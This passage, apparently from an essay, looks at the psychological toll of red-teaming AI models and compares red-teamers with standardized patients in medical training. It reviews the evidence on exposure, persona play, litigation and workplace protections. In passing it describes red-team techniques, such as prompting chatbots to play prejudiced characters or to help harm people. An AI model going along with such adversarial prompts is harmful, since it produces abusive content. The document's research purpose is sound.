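AURA's troubled participants and Anthropic's cheerful ones may all have described their experience accurately, because they did very different amounts of work. Excluding the 50 most active, Anthropic's crowd workers averaged fewer than 30 conversations each. They could complete at least ten an hour, so most of them probably spent less than three hours on the task. The 50 most active averaged about 620 conversations, or up to 62 hours, during a project that ran for eight months. The median red-teamer in AURA spent 62 hours on harmful content in just over four weeks.

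The experts who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI had light workloads too. The Financial Times (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of them and reported that they each worked at most 40 hours, spread over several months. AURA's median red-teamer gets more exposure than that in three weeks.

Some evidence from content moderation suggests that the amount of exposure matters. In a survey of 188 moderators that Pendse and colleagues cite, those who saw distressing content more often had higher levels of sustained distress. Moderators do not play a persona, however, so a limit on hours that is safe for them might be too high or needlessly low for red-teamers.

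The crowd workers also had more control over what they wrote about. Someone who could not bear to write about child abuse could spend the session trying to make the chatbot lie or swear. Child abuse, self-harm and terrorism were among the less common subjects. Some workers used a fill-in-the-blank template to request one insult after another, which takes little imagination and probably stirs little feeling. An employee whose job is to test for child endangerment cannot switch to another subject, and Gillespie and colleagues note that people who red-team for their own employer may be unable to refuse a request.

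The output also differed in severity. Anthropic's chatbot produced only text, and the workers rated about 35% of their attempts to get harmful answers as successful. Six of AURA's nine red-teamers worked with images, with or without text, and a realistic picture of violence is harder to shrug off than a clumsy insult from a 2022 chatbot.

Finally, the two projects asked about different things. Anthropic asked workers how the task they had just completed made them feel, while Zhang and colleagues asked about sleep, nightmares and intrusive thoughts, which appear later if they appear at all. A red-teamer could enjoy outwitting a chatbot all afternoon and then lie awake that night, and Anthropic's questionnaire would have missed the sleeplessness. SPs in Ghent similarly felt content after a performance and still had trouble sleeping.

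### Red-teamers' own accounts

Red-teaming can distress people who have other careers. Evan Selinger, a philosophy professor at the Rochester Institute of Technology, and Brenda Leong, a law firm partner who specializes in AI governance, wrote about their red-teaming in the Boston Globe in January 2024. In a passage that Pendse and colleagues quote, they write that they expect to remember a dead face, swinging from a hand that gripped its hair, "for way too long". They say that spending hours pushing a system to see how it handles extreme situations "takes a deep emotional toll". When they discussed the article on the radio, WBUR (2024) reported that some red-teamers were asking for more support.

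Selinger and Leong saw the face, and a content moderator who saw it might remember it just as long without having played a persona. But Gillespie and colleagues quote another line from the article, a suggested motto for red teams: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." That line is about the role, because a red-teamer has to think of the harm before the model can produce it. Selinger and Leong had to invent such things and also see them, so we can't tell from their account how much each affected them.

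Four red-teamers from Meta made a similar appeal at the hacking conference DEF CON in 2024, asking their audience to "be kind to your red teams!" because red-teamers deal with some of humanity's worst subjects. People who write articles or give talks about their distress are unlikely to be typical. Their accounts are good evidence that the work upsets some red-teamers, including well-paid professionals who can speak publicly, but not of how many others it upsets.

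It is also hard to tell whether red-teamers who don't seek help are unharmed. When volunteers tested language models at DEF CON in 2023, therapists were on call but nobody used them, and the organizers took this as a sign that the event had been safe. Gillespie and colleagues object that people may have needed help without seeking it, because of stigma or because they did not know it was available. Volunteers who became distressed only after going home would not have seen an on-site therapist either. The lack of visits is therefore weak evidence that the event was safe, though the organizers may still be right, since a volunteer at a conference probably does much less of this work than an employee.

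### The lawsuit against Scale AI

The most serious claims come from contractors who train AI models. On 17 January 2025, six of them filed a proposed class action, Schuster v. Scale AI, in a federal court in northern California. They accuse Scale AI and two related firms, Outlier AI and Smart Ecosystem, of negligence and unsafe working conditions (Morgante, 2025, *AI Trainers Exposed to 'Deeply Unsettling' Content File Suit*). They hope to represent thousands of other contractors, known as "taskers", who worked through Scale AI's platform Outlier.

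*Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit*, a summary of the complaint, describes one plaintiff's account of what amounts to adversarial data generation. She says she had to find an image that fitted a category of sexual crime, then write questions asking the model how to bring about what the image showed. To do this, she had to write as someone who wanted to hurt the woman in the picture. She says she also had to judge whether extremely graphic prompts and images were "safe" or "unsafe".

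Another plaintiff alleges that she had to answer questions from real people, some of whom said they wanted to kill themselves. This is closer to staffing a crisis line than to playing a role. She says she lacked the assurance an SP has when portraying a suicidal patient, that nobody's life depends on the conversation.

The plaintiffs say the work caused nightmares, insomnia, depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder, and made it hard for them to function at work and in their relationships. They also allege that the companies did not warn them during hiring, ignored taskers who asked to see the therapist the companies claimed to provide, and retaliated against some who raised concerns. Workforce Bulletin's *Training Artificial Intelligence and Employer Liability*, a law firm's article for employers, adds that some plaintiffs say they had to hold traumatic conversations with a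 model for hours. It also says the complaint refers to moral injury and to "institutional betrayal", an employer's failure to prevent distressing conditions or respond to them properly.

These are allegations that the court had not ruled on when the article appeared. If they are true, some people who write harmful prompts have become far more ill than you would expect from AURA's averages. Even a victory for the plaintiffs would not settle whether writing the prompts caused the harm, because the tasker who wrote them also reviewed graphic material, and others mainly answered or monitored. The court could also decide whether a company was negligent without finding out what share of taskers fell ill.

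### What researchers have yet to measure

None of this evidence shows how many red-teamers the work harms. The nine in AURA were volunteers recruited through companies and referrals, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may favour people who have stayed in the work. The AURA sample is also very small. Even if it were random, the five of nine who used professional support would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 21% to 86%.

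Neither project followed red-teamers over time. Zhang and colleagues surveyed people once, in a summer when red-teaming was barely established as a full-time job. Anthropic's researchers hoped to track their reviewers' feelings and at first planned a questionnaire after every ten tasks, but they sent it out by hand and received replies sporadically.

The studies also lack a comparison group. Zhang and colleagues' moderators could have served as one, since they see similar material without playing a persona, but the sleep and nightmare results were published only for all content workers together. Zhang and colleagues call for research that compares people who generate harmful material with people who only view it. Until someone does this research, a red team cannot know whether to worry more about the time its members spend playing a persona or reading the results.

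More recent work has not filled these gaps. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) is larger than AURA's interview study, with 26 interviews and observation at three public red-teaming events. But it focuses mainly on how to red-team, who should take part and whose interests the work protects. Pendse and colleagues address mental health directly, but they reason from other occupations, such as acting and conflict photography, instead of surveying red-teamers.

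A company with a large red team could learn a lot by copying the Maastricht survey of SPs, as long as it included people who had left and asked its moderators the same questions. The survey would be cheap, but companies have reasons to avoid it. Gillespie and colleagues point out that monitoring workers' wellbeing can become entangled with surveillance, and that very bad results would increase an employer's legal liability. Non-disclosure agreements have also stopped workers from talking about their conditions. To encourage people to take part, Zhang and colleagues didn't ask who employed them, so nobody can tell whether the most distressed participants worked for the same company.

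## Is playing a perpetrator riskier than playing a patient?

Nobody seems to have compared people who play perpetrators with people who play patients, so any answer must rest on indirect evidence. Pendse and colleagues make the fullest case that red-teaming carries a psychological risk of its own. They draw on research about soldiers, slaughterhouse workers and volunteers who gave electric shocks to a virtual woman. This research makes an extra risk plausible, but most of it concerns people who did real harm, and some of the other evidence Pendse and colleagues cite shows that playing patients can be risky too.

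### From watching harm to taking part in it

Pendse and colleagues begin with content moderators, many of whom the work distresses, and argue that red-teamers face something more. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Moderators review harmful material that already exists, while red-teamers play malicious users and help the model create it.
2. People who take part in violence have psychological problems that exposure to violence alone does not explain.
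3. Taking part can change how people see themselves and leave them with guilt and shame.
4. People can become distressed even when they harm only a virtual character and know that it isn't real.
5. Red-teaming therefore carries a risk that moderation does not, and employers should provide mental health support just as they provide firefighters with protective clothing.

Red-teamers see much of the same material as moderators, which is reason enough to support them whether or not the rest of the argument holds. Any evidence that playing a perpetrator adds to the danger has to come from the argument's three middle steps.

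### Soldiers who killed

Pendse and colleagues cite several studies of American veterans. One of them, *The Impact of Reported Direct and Indirect Killing on Mental Health Symptoms* (Maguen, Lucenko and colleagues, 2010), analysed screening questionnaires from 2,797 soldiers who had returned from Iraq. Forty percent reported that they had killed someone or had reason to believe that others had died because of their actions. These soldiers had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) than the others, even after the researchers adjusted for personal characteristics and for combat exposure, which they measured by asking whether a soldier had been wounded, seen dead bodies or seen someone killed.

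But the adjustment removed most of the difference. Killing had a correlation of 0.21 with PTSD symptoms before the adjustment and a link of 0.07 on a comparable scale after it, while the adjusted figure for combat exposure was 0.26. The comparison slightly favors combat exposure, which was measured with three questions, while killing was measured with one. But three yes-or-no questions are still a crude measure of combat. If the soldiers who killed had also been in heavier fighting than the questions could capture, even 0.07 overstates the link between killing itself and symptoms.

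The results for other problems were mixed. Soldiers who had killed had about 1.5 times the odds of relationship problems, which combat exposure did not predict. Combat exposure predicted depression, but killing did not. So killing may well have its own consequences, but soldiers who only witness it are also at risk.

*Posttraumatic stress disorder according to DSM-5 and DSM-IV diagnostic criteria*, a study of 95 Congolese former fighters, found a larger difference. Eighteen named violence they had committed as the most stressful event of their lives. Of these, 72% met the criteria for PTSD, compared with 44% of those who named something they had suffered or witnessed. But fighters who were never troubled by their own violence would have named some other event, so the 18 were bound to include those it troubled most.

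Taking part in violence doesn't distress everyone. *Combat high or traumatic stress* cites growing evidence that some fighters find violent acts appealing. In an interview for POV's *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*, Maguen says that even people who experience killing as traumatic don't inevitably develop PTSD.

These situations are very different from typing to a chatbot. The soldiers and fighters took part in real violence, usually while in danger themselves. A red-teamer who gets a chatbot to write a death threat is safe at a desk, and nobody receives the threat. Slaughterhouse workers are not at war, but they do kill animals, and according to Pendse and colleagues they also have PTSD symptoms and higher rates of depression and anxiety. At most, these studies show that doing real harm can add to the effects of seeing it.

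### Electric shocks for a virtual woman

Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments to show that pretend harm can also distress people. In the 1960s Milgram had volunteers give what they believed were electric shocks to a stranger, and in one version 65% continued to the maximum of 450 volts. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) replaced the stranger with a computer-generated woman. Their 34 participants gave her a memory test and "shocked" her for every wrong answer, raising the voltage each time. They all knew that neither the woman nor the shocks were real.

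Twenty-three participants saw and heard the woman. She became increasingly uncomfortable, protested that she had "never agreed to this", and finally slumped forward. Twelve of them said they had wanted to stop, and six of those did stop early. When she failed to answer a question near the end, eight participants read it out again, although they knew nobody could hear it. Participants' heart rates rose as the session went on. One participant said she had to keep reminding herself that no one was getting hurt.

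The other 11 participants were in a situation more like a red-teamer's. After a brief introduction they could no longer see or hear the woman, and her answers appeared only as text. All 11 gave every shock, and only one had wanted to stop. Pendse and colleagues write that these participants still showed significant, though weaker, physiological stress responses, which is more than Slater and colleagues found. The text group's skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, did increase around the shocks. But skin conductance measures arousal of any kind, and for each shock the participant had to turn a dial and press a button, and heard a loud buzz. Slater and colleagues used heart rate to judge whether the arousal was stressful. The text group's heart rates rose when the session began, as the other group's did, but they didn't rise further and showed no significant change around the shocks.

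Pendse and colleagues also write that harming virtual characters can cause "extended states of distress". The experiment could not have shown this, because it ended after about ten minutes of shocks, five minutes of rest and an interview. A critic quoted in the review *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* called the experience "capable of traumatizing its subject despite its virtual nature". That is a reasonable worry about research ethics, but Slater and colleagues did not report that anyone was traumatized.

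The study also doesn't show that text is harmless. Participants in the text version may have stayed calm because the woman never protested, rather than because they were reading. Slater and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what would have happened if she had protested in writing. In a pilot, they showed three people a woman who gave no sign of discomfort, and one thought he saw some anyway and felt uneasy about continuing. Someone who reads a chatbot's vivid description of a victim's suffering has much more to react to than the text group did. Pendse and colleagues expect voice-based AI systems to be unsettling in new ways, and the strong reactions of the people who saw and heard the woman give this some support.

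A more important difference is that the experiment's participants hurt the character in front of them, whereas a red-teamer usually asks the chatbot to help hurt somebody else, whom the red-teamer only imagines. The participants also gave the shocks as themselves. A red-teamer can blame the persona, which might make the harm easier to dismiss, but he also has to think like someone who wants to cause it.

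### Guilt and self-image

Pendse and colleagues use two theories to explain why taking part might hurt people. One is moral injury. People can suffer it by witnessing a wrong as well as by committing one, so the theory is no reason to expect more of it in red-teamers than in moderators.

Moral injury also requires people to believe that something wrong has happened. A red-teamer may see nothing wrong in exposing a fault he thinks the developer will fix, but if he suspects the developer will ignore his report, he may feel he produced something cruel for nothing. Experts told Ofcom that firms sometimes fail to fix the faults, so how a red-teamer feels about the work may depend partly on what the company does with it.

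Self-discrepancy theory, which the psychologist Tory Higgins published in 1987, fits red-teaming better. According to Higgins, people become distressed when the person they think they are differs from the person they would like to be or ought to be. Depending on the gap, they may feel guilty, ashamed or anxious, even if nobody was hurt. A red-teamer who finds it easy to invent ways to torment someone may conclude that he is crueller than he thought. But some content moderators, who don't play anyone, have also wondered whether being able to do their job meant that something was wrong with them.

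Neither theory is evidence that red-teamers suffer in these ways, but self-discrepancy theory does make predictions that a company could check with two or three questions at the end of each session. If red-teamers judge themselves by what they come up with, they should feel worse after inventing a persona's cruelty than after using someone else's prompts, and worse after a successful attack than after a failed one.

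### Actors who kept their patients' symptoms

Pendse and colleagues also worry that red-teamers may take on characteristics of the people they play. They cite Seton, who coined the term "postdramatic stress" for the lasting effects of a role on an actor. Seton described actors who played patients with depression or progressing stages of cancer for medical trainees and then began to have similar symptoms in their daily lives. Seton and other writers also describe professional actors who mistook a character's thoughts for their own, had nightmares about the character's traumas, or re-enacted parts of a role while psychotic.

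The actors with symptoms of depression and cancer were doing the work of SPs, playing characters who had harmed nobody. If anything, their cases are evidence that playing a patient is risky, and they can't show that playing a perpetrator is riskier.

These accounts of individual cases are good evidence that such things happen to some actors, but we can't tell from them how often they happen or whether the role caused them. For example, a person who becomes psychotic soon after a play may act out the role because it is fresh in his memory. The Paris study of SPs is more informative about physical symptoms that match a role, because it counted them and found them in about one in five SPs.

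It's unclear how much of this applies to red-teamers. An actor usually rehearses one character and performs it with voice and body, while a red-teamer may write as a recruiter in the morning and a stalker in the afternoon. Pendse and colleagues point out that some content moderators have adopted the fringe views they read at work, which is a good reason to worry about red-teamers who spend weeks learning how extremists talk. But moderators don't play extremists, which suggests that reading such views can be enough to make someone adopt them.

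### SPs who play bigots

Medicine offers a closer comparison, because some SPs play aggressors. *Use of Simulated Patient Encounters to Teach Residents to Respond to Patients* (Eisenberg and Kieffer, 2019) describes a workshop at a New Hampshire hospital where first-year residents, newly qualified doctors in specialist training, practised responding to SPs who played patients discriminating against staff. In a workshop for children's doctors, *Responding to Families Who Express Biases*, SPs play relatives who make prejudiced remarks about staff in front of a child, represented by a manikin. The workshop has been part of residents' annual training for four academic years. Its developers adapted the remarks so that no participant would feel directly targeted.

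There seems to be very little research on what it is like to play a bigot. *Simulation for Teaching on Racial Microaggressions and Bystander Intervention*, a guide for educators, recommends choosing the actors carefully and briefing them before the students arrive. To avoid stereotypes, it also advises against always casting the same kind of person, such as elderly white people, as the aggressor. This would also stop the same few SPs from getting all the unpleasant parts. The Adelaide interviews covered some roles that were difficult because of the SP's own behaviour, such as that of a delirious patient, but Wiechula and colleagues did not report on them separately.

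An SP who plays a racist has to insult a real person, who may have heard the same words from real patients, whereas a red-teamer can write something much worse without anyone hearing it. In other ways the SP's job is easier. An educator has usually decided what she will say, so she doesn't have to wonder what kind of person she is to have thought of it. Her session also goes well if the doctor stands up to her, while a red-teamer succeeds when the model gives in.

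Researchers have paid more attention to SPs who play the person being mistreated. For *Addressing microaggressions in racially charged patient-provider interactions*, a pilot trial, researchers hired four Black actors to play patients whose requests might bring out clinicians' stereotypes. One patient was a low-income mother of five who wanted help having another child, and another was a man who wanted relief from chronic pain after an accident at work. If a clinician treats such a patient coldly, the actor can't dismiss the coldness as part of the script, because the clinician may treat the actor the same way outside the simulation.

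Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Engaging and supporting standardized patients involved in equity-seeking healthcare training*, interviewed 15 SPs in Canada and the United States who took part in simulations about diversity and inclusion. Their roles included transgender people, sex workers and members of racial minorities. Many were glad to do something for people who are often treated badly in health care. But the researchers warn that SPs who identify with the person they play risk reliving their own trauma, and that such simulations may simply shift harm from real patients to SPs. Some interviewees were also unsure "how far is too far" when playing a role. The study did not include SPs who refuse such roles or had quit because of them, so it may understate the harm.

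On this evidence, playing the victim of prejudice may well be harder on a person than playing the bigot. Workshops on bias would be a good place to test this. A programme could recruit SPs willing to play either part, assign the parts at random, and ask everyone the same questions before the session, immediately afterwards and a week later. The results would separate the effect of playing a perpetrator from most other differences between the two jobs, though they would not settle the question for people who type to chatbots.

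### Hazards that only one job has

Those other differences are large, and some of them make an SP's job more dangerous. Students physically examine SPs, and in their standards, Lewis and colleagues tell educators to watch for needles and other sharp objects, allergens, poor air and live defibrillators. A red-teamer at a keyboard faces none of these hazards, although the standards do not include data on how often they injure SPs.

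SPs also perform live. Dong, Altshuler and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological safety in health professions education*, write that performance anxiety is common among SPs as well as students, and that SPs are more at risk of being marginalized than anyone else in a simulation centre. Their commentary draws on their experience, the literature and 15 workshops, but doesn't include measurements of SPs' anxiety. Still, an SP being examined by a student can't pause to think or take a break before responding, as a red-teamer usually can with a chatbot. SPs must also start again with each new student, though researchers have yet to show that this repetition causes symptoms.

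There is better evidence that standardized patients can be upset by how the other person responds, as the actors in Bogotá were when health workers responded badly to their stories of abuse. A chatbot may respond just as badly to a red-teamer who plays a victim, but the red-teamer's job is to find faults in the product, so he can treat the response as one.

Helping students learn is also one of the main rewards of the job. SPs in Adelaide told Wiechula and colleagues how much they enjoyed seeing a student suddenly understand something. One noticed that a young man was terrified of having to help a patient put on a bra, so they did it together. A red-teamer has no student to help and may never learn whether anyone fixed the faults they found. According to Pendse and colleagues, content moderators felt best about their work when they knew it had made a difference, for example by helping to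 save a child, but they seldom found out. It is reasonable to expect the same of red-teamers, although no one has shown that working without a student harms them, and it also spares them from seeing students cry.

Secrecy is another plausible burden. Many red-teamers must keep the faults they find confidential, and Pendse and colleagues fear that this also makes it risky for them to talk about their distress. Content moderators who talked to colleagues tended to be less distressed. Non-disclosure agreements do not usually prevent colleagues from talking to each other, so a red-teamer who works alone at home may suffer more from secrecy than one who works in a team. SPs must also respect confidentiality, but they can generally tell their families what they do.

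The best-documented hazard for red-teamers is the harmful output itself. An SP's acted pain ends when the student leaves, but a red-teamer who succeeds must then examine and describe the resulting text or picture. Moderators' distress shows that such material can hurt even people who had no part in making it.

Most of these burdens have little to do with playing a perpetrator. A red-teamer who poses as a suicidal teenager also works in secret, has no student to teach, and may have to read a reply that encourages the teenager to die. Only the guilt of having thought like an abuser, and of having succeeded, is specific to playing a perpetrator, and so far the only evidence for it is a few red-teamers' remarks. Red teams that test both kinds of user could learn more by comparing how their members feel after playing each.

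## How can role-players refuse, limit or stop a role?

The 2017 standards of the Association of Standardized Patient Educators (ASPE) provide for standardized patients to turn down a role they know would upset them, and to stop partway through one that they find upsetting. Red-teamers seem to have no comparable shared rules, so what they can refuse depends on who hired them and, for freelancers, on how much pay they can afford to lose.

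### From planning a session to reporting harm

Suppose an SP educator needs someone to play a suicidal patient for a day of teaching. Lewis and colleagues' rules require her to consider the SP's safety before she calls anyone. She has to plan how many performances and breaks the SP will have, and how physically, mentally and emotionally demanding the role will be (rule 1.1.1). The rule contains no numbers. Any number would have been a guess, because researchers haven't established how many performances are too many, but without one an overworked SP can't cite a limit.

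The educator then screens SPs to make sure that the role suits them and will not compromise their psychological or physical safety (1.1.3). An SP can opt out of any activity she feels is not appropriate for her (1.1.4). This right is broad because she doesn't have to convince the educator. However, the rule doesn't mention pay, so a programme could follow it and still not pay an SP who withdraws on the morning of the session.

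If the SP accepts, the educator briefs her on the guidelines and limits of the activity (1.1.5). The educator must also tell the SP and the client, such as the medical school that ordered the session, when and how they can end a simulation they consider harmful (1.1.7). Unlike opting out, ending a simulation also stops it for the student. An SP who has not heard the criteria in advance may keep going for fear of ruining a student's examination.

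Rule 1.1.8 covers time for de-roling or debriefing after the session. The educator must also watch for and respond to adverse effects on SPs (1.1.9), and have a process for SPs and clients to report them (1.1.10). A single check at the end of the day is not enough, because in the Paris study, most of the SPs who reported matching symptoms during the following week had reported none on the day itself.

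Throughout the process, educators must also respect the boundaries that SPs set for themselves, for example on modesty or touch (1.3.1), and give them enough information to decide whether to take part (1.3.2). An SP who is told only that there is "a psychiatric case on Tuesday" can't judge whether to use her right to opt out.

### Expert agreement, not trials

These rules came from a modified Delphi process, in which experts comment on a draft in several rounds until they agree. In December 2013, nine experts from the United States and Canada, chosen by two ASPE officers, identified the main areas the standards should cover. Eleven reviewers, five from outside North America, then examined the draft. A final group of seven revised it in 2016 and prepared it for publication. Lewis and colleagues describe the standards as a consensus that draws on evidence and practice, and call some of the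 guidance aspirational.

Nobody seems to have run a trial in which some programmes follow the rules and others don't, so we don't know how much harm the rules prevent. Some rules, such as letting a distressed person leave a role, hardly need a trial. Trials would be more useful for rules with drawbacks, such as screening, which excludes people from work, or extra breaks, which require more SPs.

ASPE is still working on the standards. Its *Standards of Practice Committee* lists a revised version among its goals for 2026.

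### How far programmes follow the rules

It is also unclear how many programmes follow the rules. For *Advancing professionalization in human simulation*, Brem, Hoelzer and colleagues interviewed 12 SP educators on six continents, whose programmes had eight to 450 SPs. The educators found the standards useful, especially for writing policies and persuading others that SPs need protection. But one educator, who worked where few people appreciated what SPs do, did not feel able to tell anyone how things ought to be done. Another wanted more accountability, because any programme can claim to follow the standards.

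Two of the researchers had helped write the standards, and ASPE funded the study, so the educators' criticisms are more convincing than their praise. Twelve interviews also can't provide an adherence rate.

Accreditation is a stricter test, since outsiders examine a programme's records. Galin's *ASPE Accreditation in Human Simulation* reports that 19 programmes applied in ASPE's first cycle, which ended in May 2025. Eighteen received full accreditation and one received provisional. This high pass rate is weak evidence about other programmes, because those that expected to fail had no reason to apply.

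The application form from ASPE (2026) requires applicants to describe their practices and supply documents that show at least two years of adherence. It condenses the 19 safe-work practices into five elements, which include informed decisions, SPs' boundaries and the selection of SPs. None mentions opting out or ending a simulation. A reviewer may still ask about either, but an applicant could easily leave them out. ASPE reviews only eight to ten applications per cycle. At ten a year, it would need almost 19 years to review all the American medical school campuses that advertise their use of SPs.

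The Society for Simulation in Healthcare, a larger accrediting body, has its own rules for programmes that use SPs. Its *Human Simulation Accreditation Standards Companion Document* (2024) has two criteria that bear on refusing or limiting a role:

- A programme must describe and document how it protects SPs when it designs an activity. It can submit an opt-out procedure, for example, or a plan that shows the number of rotations and breaks.
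- It must describe how it promotes SPs' safety in training. The guidance mentions possible triggers, help for SPs in distress, and the chance to opt out "before and during an activity".

The words "and during" make this clearer than ASPE's opt-out rule, which does not specify when an SP may withdraw. But a written description is enough to meet the second criterion, and the society stresses that its examples of evidence are not prescriptive. A programme might therefore win accreditation with an opt-out policy that its SPs rarely use. The society piloted the standards with eight programmes before opening them to applicants in July 2025 (*New SSH Accreditation Focus*, 2025). More than 290 programmes hold some form of accreditation from the society, but most earned it before these standards existed.

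### Screening by personal history

Programmes can screen SPs or ask SPs to screen themselves. The University of Alberta's *How to Self Debrief after an Intense Standardized Patient Role* advises SPs to avoid roles that are too close to difficult situations in their past. It also suggests giving up a role that an SP has played more than once and can't let go of. Self-screening spares SPs from telling an employer about a suicide attempt or an assault, but it works only if they know their limits.

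In the Paris study, SPs who had lived through something like the script had roughly three times the odds of matching symptoms. Excluding all of them, about a fifth of the group, would have prevented only about a third of the cases, and nearly two-thirds of those excluded would have had no symptoms anyway. This is a rough calculation from an imprecise estimate, but it suggests that a programme would do better to talk to an SP with such a history about the role than to ban her from it.

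Exclusion can also weaken a red team, because people with relevant experience may notice harm that others miss. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. That doesn't prove the group's ratings were more accurate, but a developer would presumably want to know about the difference.

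Kim and colleagues recruited students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea, whom many Koreans consider inferior to graduates of prestigious universities in Seoul. They wanted people who had experienced this prejudice but had no symptoms of hyperarousal, such as disturbed sleep or constant vigilance. They asked applicants about upsetting experiences with the stereotype and gave them a questionnaire on trauma symptoms. They turned away seven who showed any sign of hyperarousal and told them where to find counselling.

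The 20 people the researchers chose spent up to 45 minutes trying to make chatbots express the stereotype. Many asked the chatbot to play a prejudiced character, such as an interviewer or a relative. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful. Their distress and negative feelings rose sharply, and they became more conscious of the stigma and thought less of their group. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One had a pounding heart and began to accept the chatbot's insults instead of disputing them, and others felt ashamed or feared for their future.

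Participants also felt they were protecting people like themselves, and their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Nobody reported lasting distress to the researchers. But the study had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether participants would have felt better testing for prejudice against somebody else.

Even so, a quarter of the participants had a worrying reaction, although the researchers had screened out the people who seemed most at risk. So a red team that screens its members still needs to give them a way to stop a role.

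### What red-teaming organizers offer

Kim and colleagues let participants pause or stop at any time, for any reason, and still receive full pay. Researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for distress and could end the session. These protections are close to what the ASPE standards require, and better on pay, but they would be expensive to provide for a large workforce.

Anthropic's crowd workers in 2022 had less supervision but could choose their topics. Choosing a topic can prevent harm that a stop button can't, because someone who avoids the topic of child abuse never sees the output that would make them stop.

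OpenAI's published guidance is less detailed. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that thinking like an adversary and handling harmful content can cause psychological harm, especially to members of marginalized groups. They call mental health resources, fair compensation and informed consent crucial, but only within one item in a list of six limitations, and they don't explain how to put these measures in place. Their advice on instructions for red-teamers covers the model, its safeguards, the areas to test and how to record results, but not how to decline a topic or when to end a session.

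Informed consent implies that a person can say no, so OpenAI may well have let its red-teamers refuse. According to OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 external red-teamers from 29 countries tested GPT-4o before its launch. With that many people, it is risky to rely on each person to ask what they may refuse. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since replaced the 2024 guidance with something more specific.

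### What crowd workers find out before they start

Crowd workers often choose a task from a short description on a website, so the person who writes the description decides how much they know about the task beforehand. In *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 task designers, most of them in industry. All had designed tasks with sensitive content, and nine had asked workers to write adversarial prompts.

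Designers' warnings to workers varied widely. One designer thought an accurate description made a warning unnecessary. Another put words such as "toxicity" in the task's keywords, and a third warned workers that the task could cause fear and depression. Designers also guessed at what workers could tolerate. One assumed regular internet users would not be shocked, while another reviewed the material with colleagues to decide how much harm was acceptable.

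Some designers gave little warning because they feared that details would scare workers away or influence their answers. The second worry makes sense if a study needs people's spontaneous reactions to a text, but it is a weak reason to withhold details from red-teamers. Someone who has to write as an abuser will learn what the task involves as soon as she reads the instructions, so she might as well be told before she accepts.

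Hardly anyone checked that designers gave adequate warnings. One designer's company reviewed every part of a task before posting it. Another designer's company had guidelines, but the designer said "there would be no consequences" for failing to inform workers. The collection of feedback was also inconsistent. One designer noticed that the platform's feedback form appeared only at the end of a task, so people who left early because the content upset them never saw it. Another made a form pop up whenever someone tried to leave. A third had stopped asking for feedback, believing that workers exaggerated.

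A second study, *Worker Discretion Advised* (Qian, Suh and colleagues, 2025), covered the workers' side too. The researchers held separate hour-long sessions with 15 task designers, 11 crowd workers and three platform representatives. They showed participants possible warnings and filters and asked what they would change. Because the sessions were separate, workers could criticize task designers without facing them.

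Most workers wanted specific warnings, but they disagreed about filters. Some wanted to block whole categories of content, while others preferred to decide task by task because a filter might cost them work. Task designers feared that too many workers would use the filters. One designer pointed out that a label such as "sensitive content" might make people avoid a task they would have found mild.

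A filter also requires workers to know in advance what will upset them. One worker had to see a violent fight in a task before realizing that they never wanted to see people getting injured. Another had become used to harmful content, which makes its damage harder to notice. Workers should therefore be able to change their limits after seeing what a task is like.

One platform representative wanted to tell workers how likely they were to see harmful content, for example a chance of 1 in 100. This is more useful than a general warning, as long as workers also know how many items they will review. Someone who reviews 100 items, each with a 1 in 100 chance of being harmful, has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one that is.

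These interview studies are small, and participants recruited many of the other participants, so the studies can't establish how often crowd workers go without a warning. They do show that workers and task designers who are trying to act responsibly can disagree about what counts as sensitive. Task designers who rely on their own sense of which texts are disturbing will sometimes fail to warn people who needed a warning.

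### When the right to refuse is real

A worker who accepts a task after reading a good warning may still want to stop partway through. In *Locating Risk*, one designer told workers that leaving early would not affect them negatively, but they would lose their pay. The longer a worker takes to realize that the task is harming her, the more she loses by leaving. At $12.50 an hour, which one worker in the later study earned, someone who quits an hour-long task after 50 minutes loses more than $10.

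Workers in the second study described this pressure. One found part of a task far too sensitive but "had no option than to complete it". Several thought anyone who left because of the content should receive at least part of the fee. A task designer agreed, and would still have used the answers from an unfinished task. Partial pay would reduce the pressure to finish but not remove it.

Higher pay can also create pressure. Workers wanted more money for disturbing tasks, and some suggested $30 to $50 an hour, but one task designer feared that higher pay would tempt people to accept tasks they could not handle. Another designer proposed paying more without advertising it. This would keep the money from influencing workers' decisions, but it would also withhold information they need to decide. Under the ASPE standards, by contrast, SPs must learn about their compensation before they accept work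 (1.3.3). A company can avoid much of this dilemma by offering an equally well-paid alternative to anyone who refuses.

A platform representative suggested a version of this, in which workers could answer either one harmful question or five extra harmless ones for the same pay. But if the five questions take much longer, workers who refuse the harmful one earn less per hour, and those who need the money most would be the least free to refuse.

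Contract work makes refusal harder even when the pay is fair. A freelancer who turns down two assignments may never hear from the company again, and she can't easily prove why. She may also know little about the work when she signs up. Two outsourced red-teamers interviewed by Ren and colleagues said their field depended on the task, so their consent when they were hired could not have covered everything they would later have to write. Employees have more security, but their manager may expect them to take on whatever needs testing.

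SPs don't always have a free choice either. Many in the Paris study had to take part for their degrees. Others are casual workers, and one educator whom Brem and colleagues interviewed worried that SPs lacked sickness or unemployment insurance when the pandemic cut their hours. For accreditation, ASPE asks programmes to make sure that SPs' status as employees, contractors or volunteers complies with institutional requirements. An SP whose status complies may still be unable to afford to refuse a role.

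Non-disclosure agreements can weaken the right to refuse. If a red-teamer can't ask a former colleague how bad an assignment was, she has only the company's description to go by when deciding whether to accept it. Some secrecy is justified. SPs must not reveal an examination case to future candidates, and a red-teamer who publishes an unfixed fault could help someone exploit it. But neither reason justifies secrecy about hours, pay or distress.

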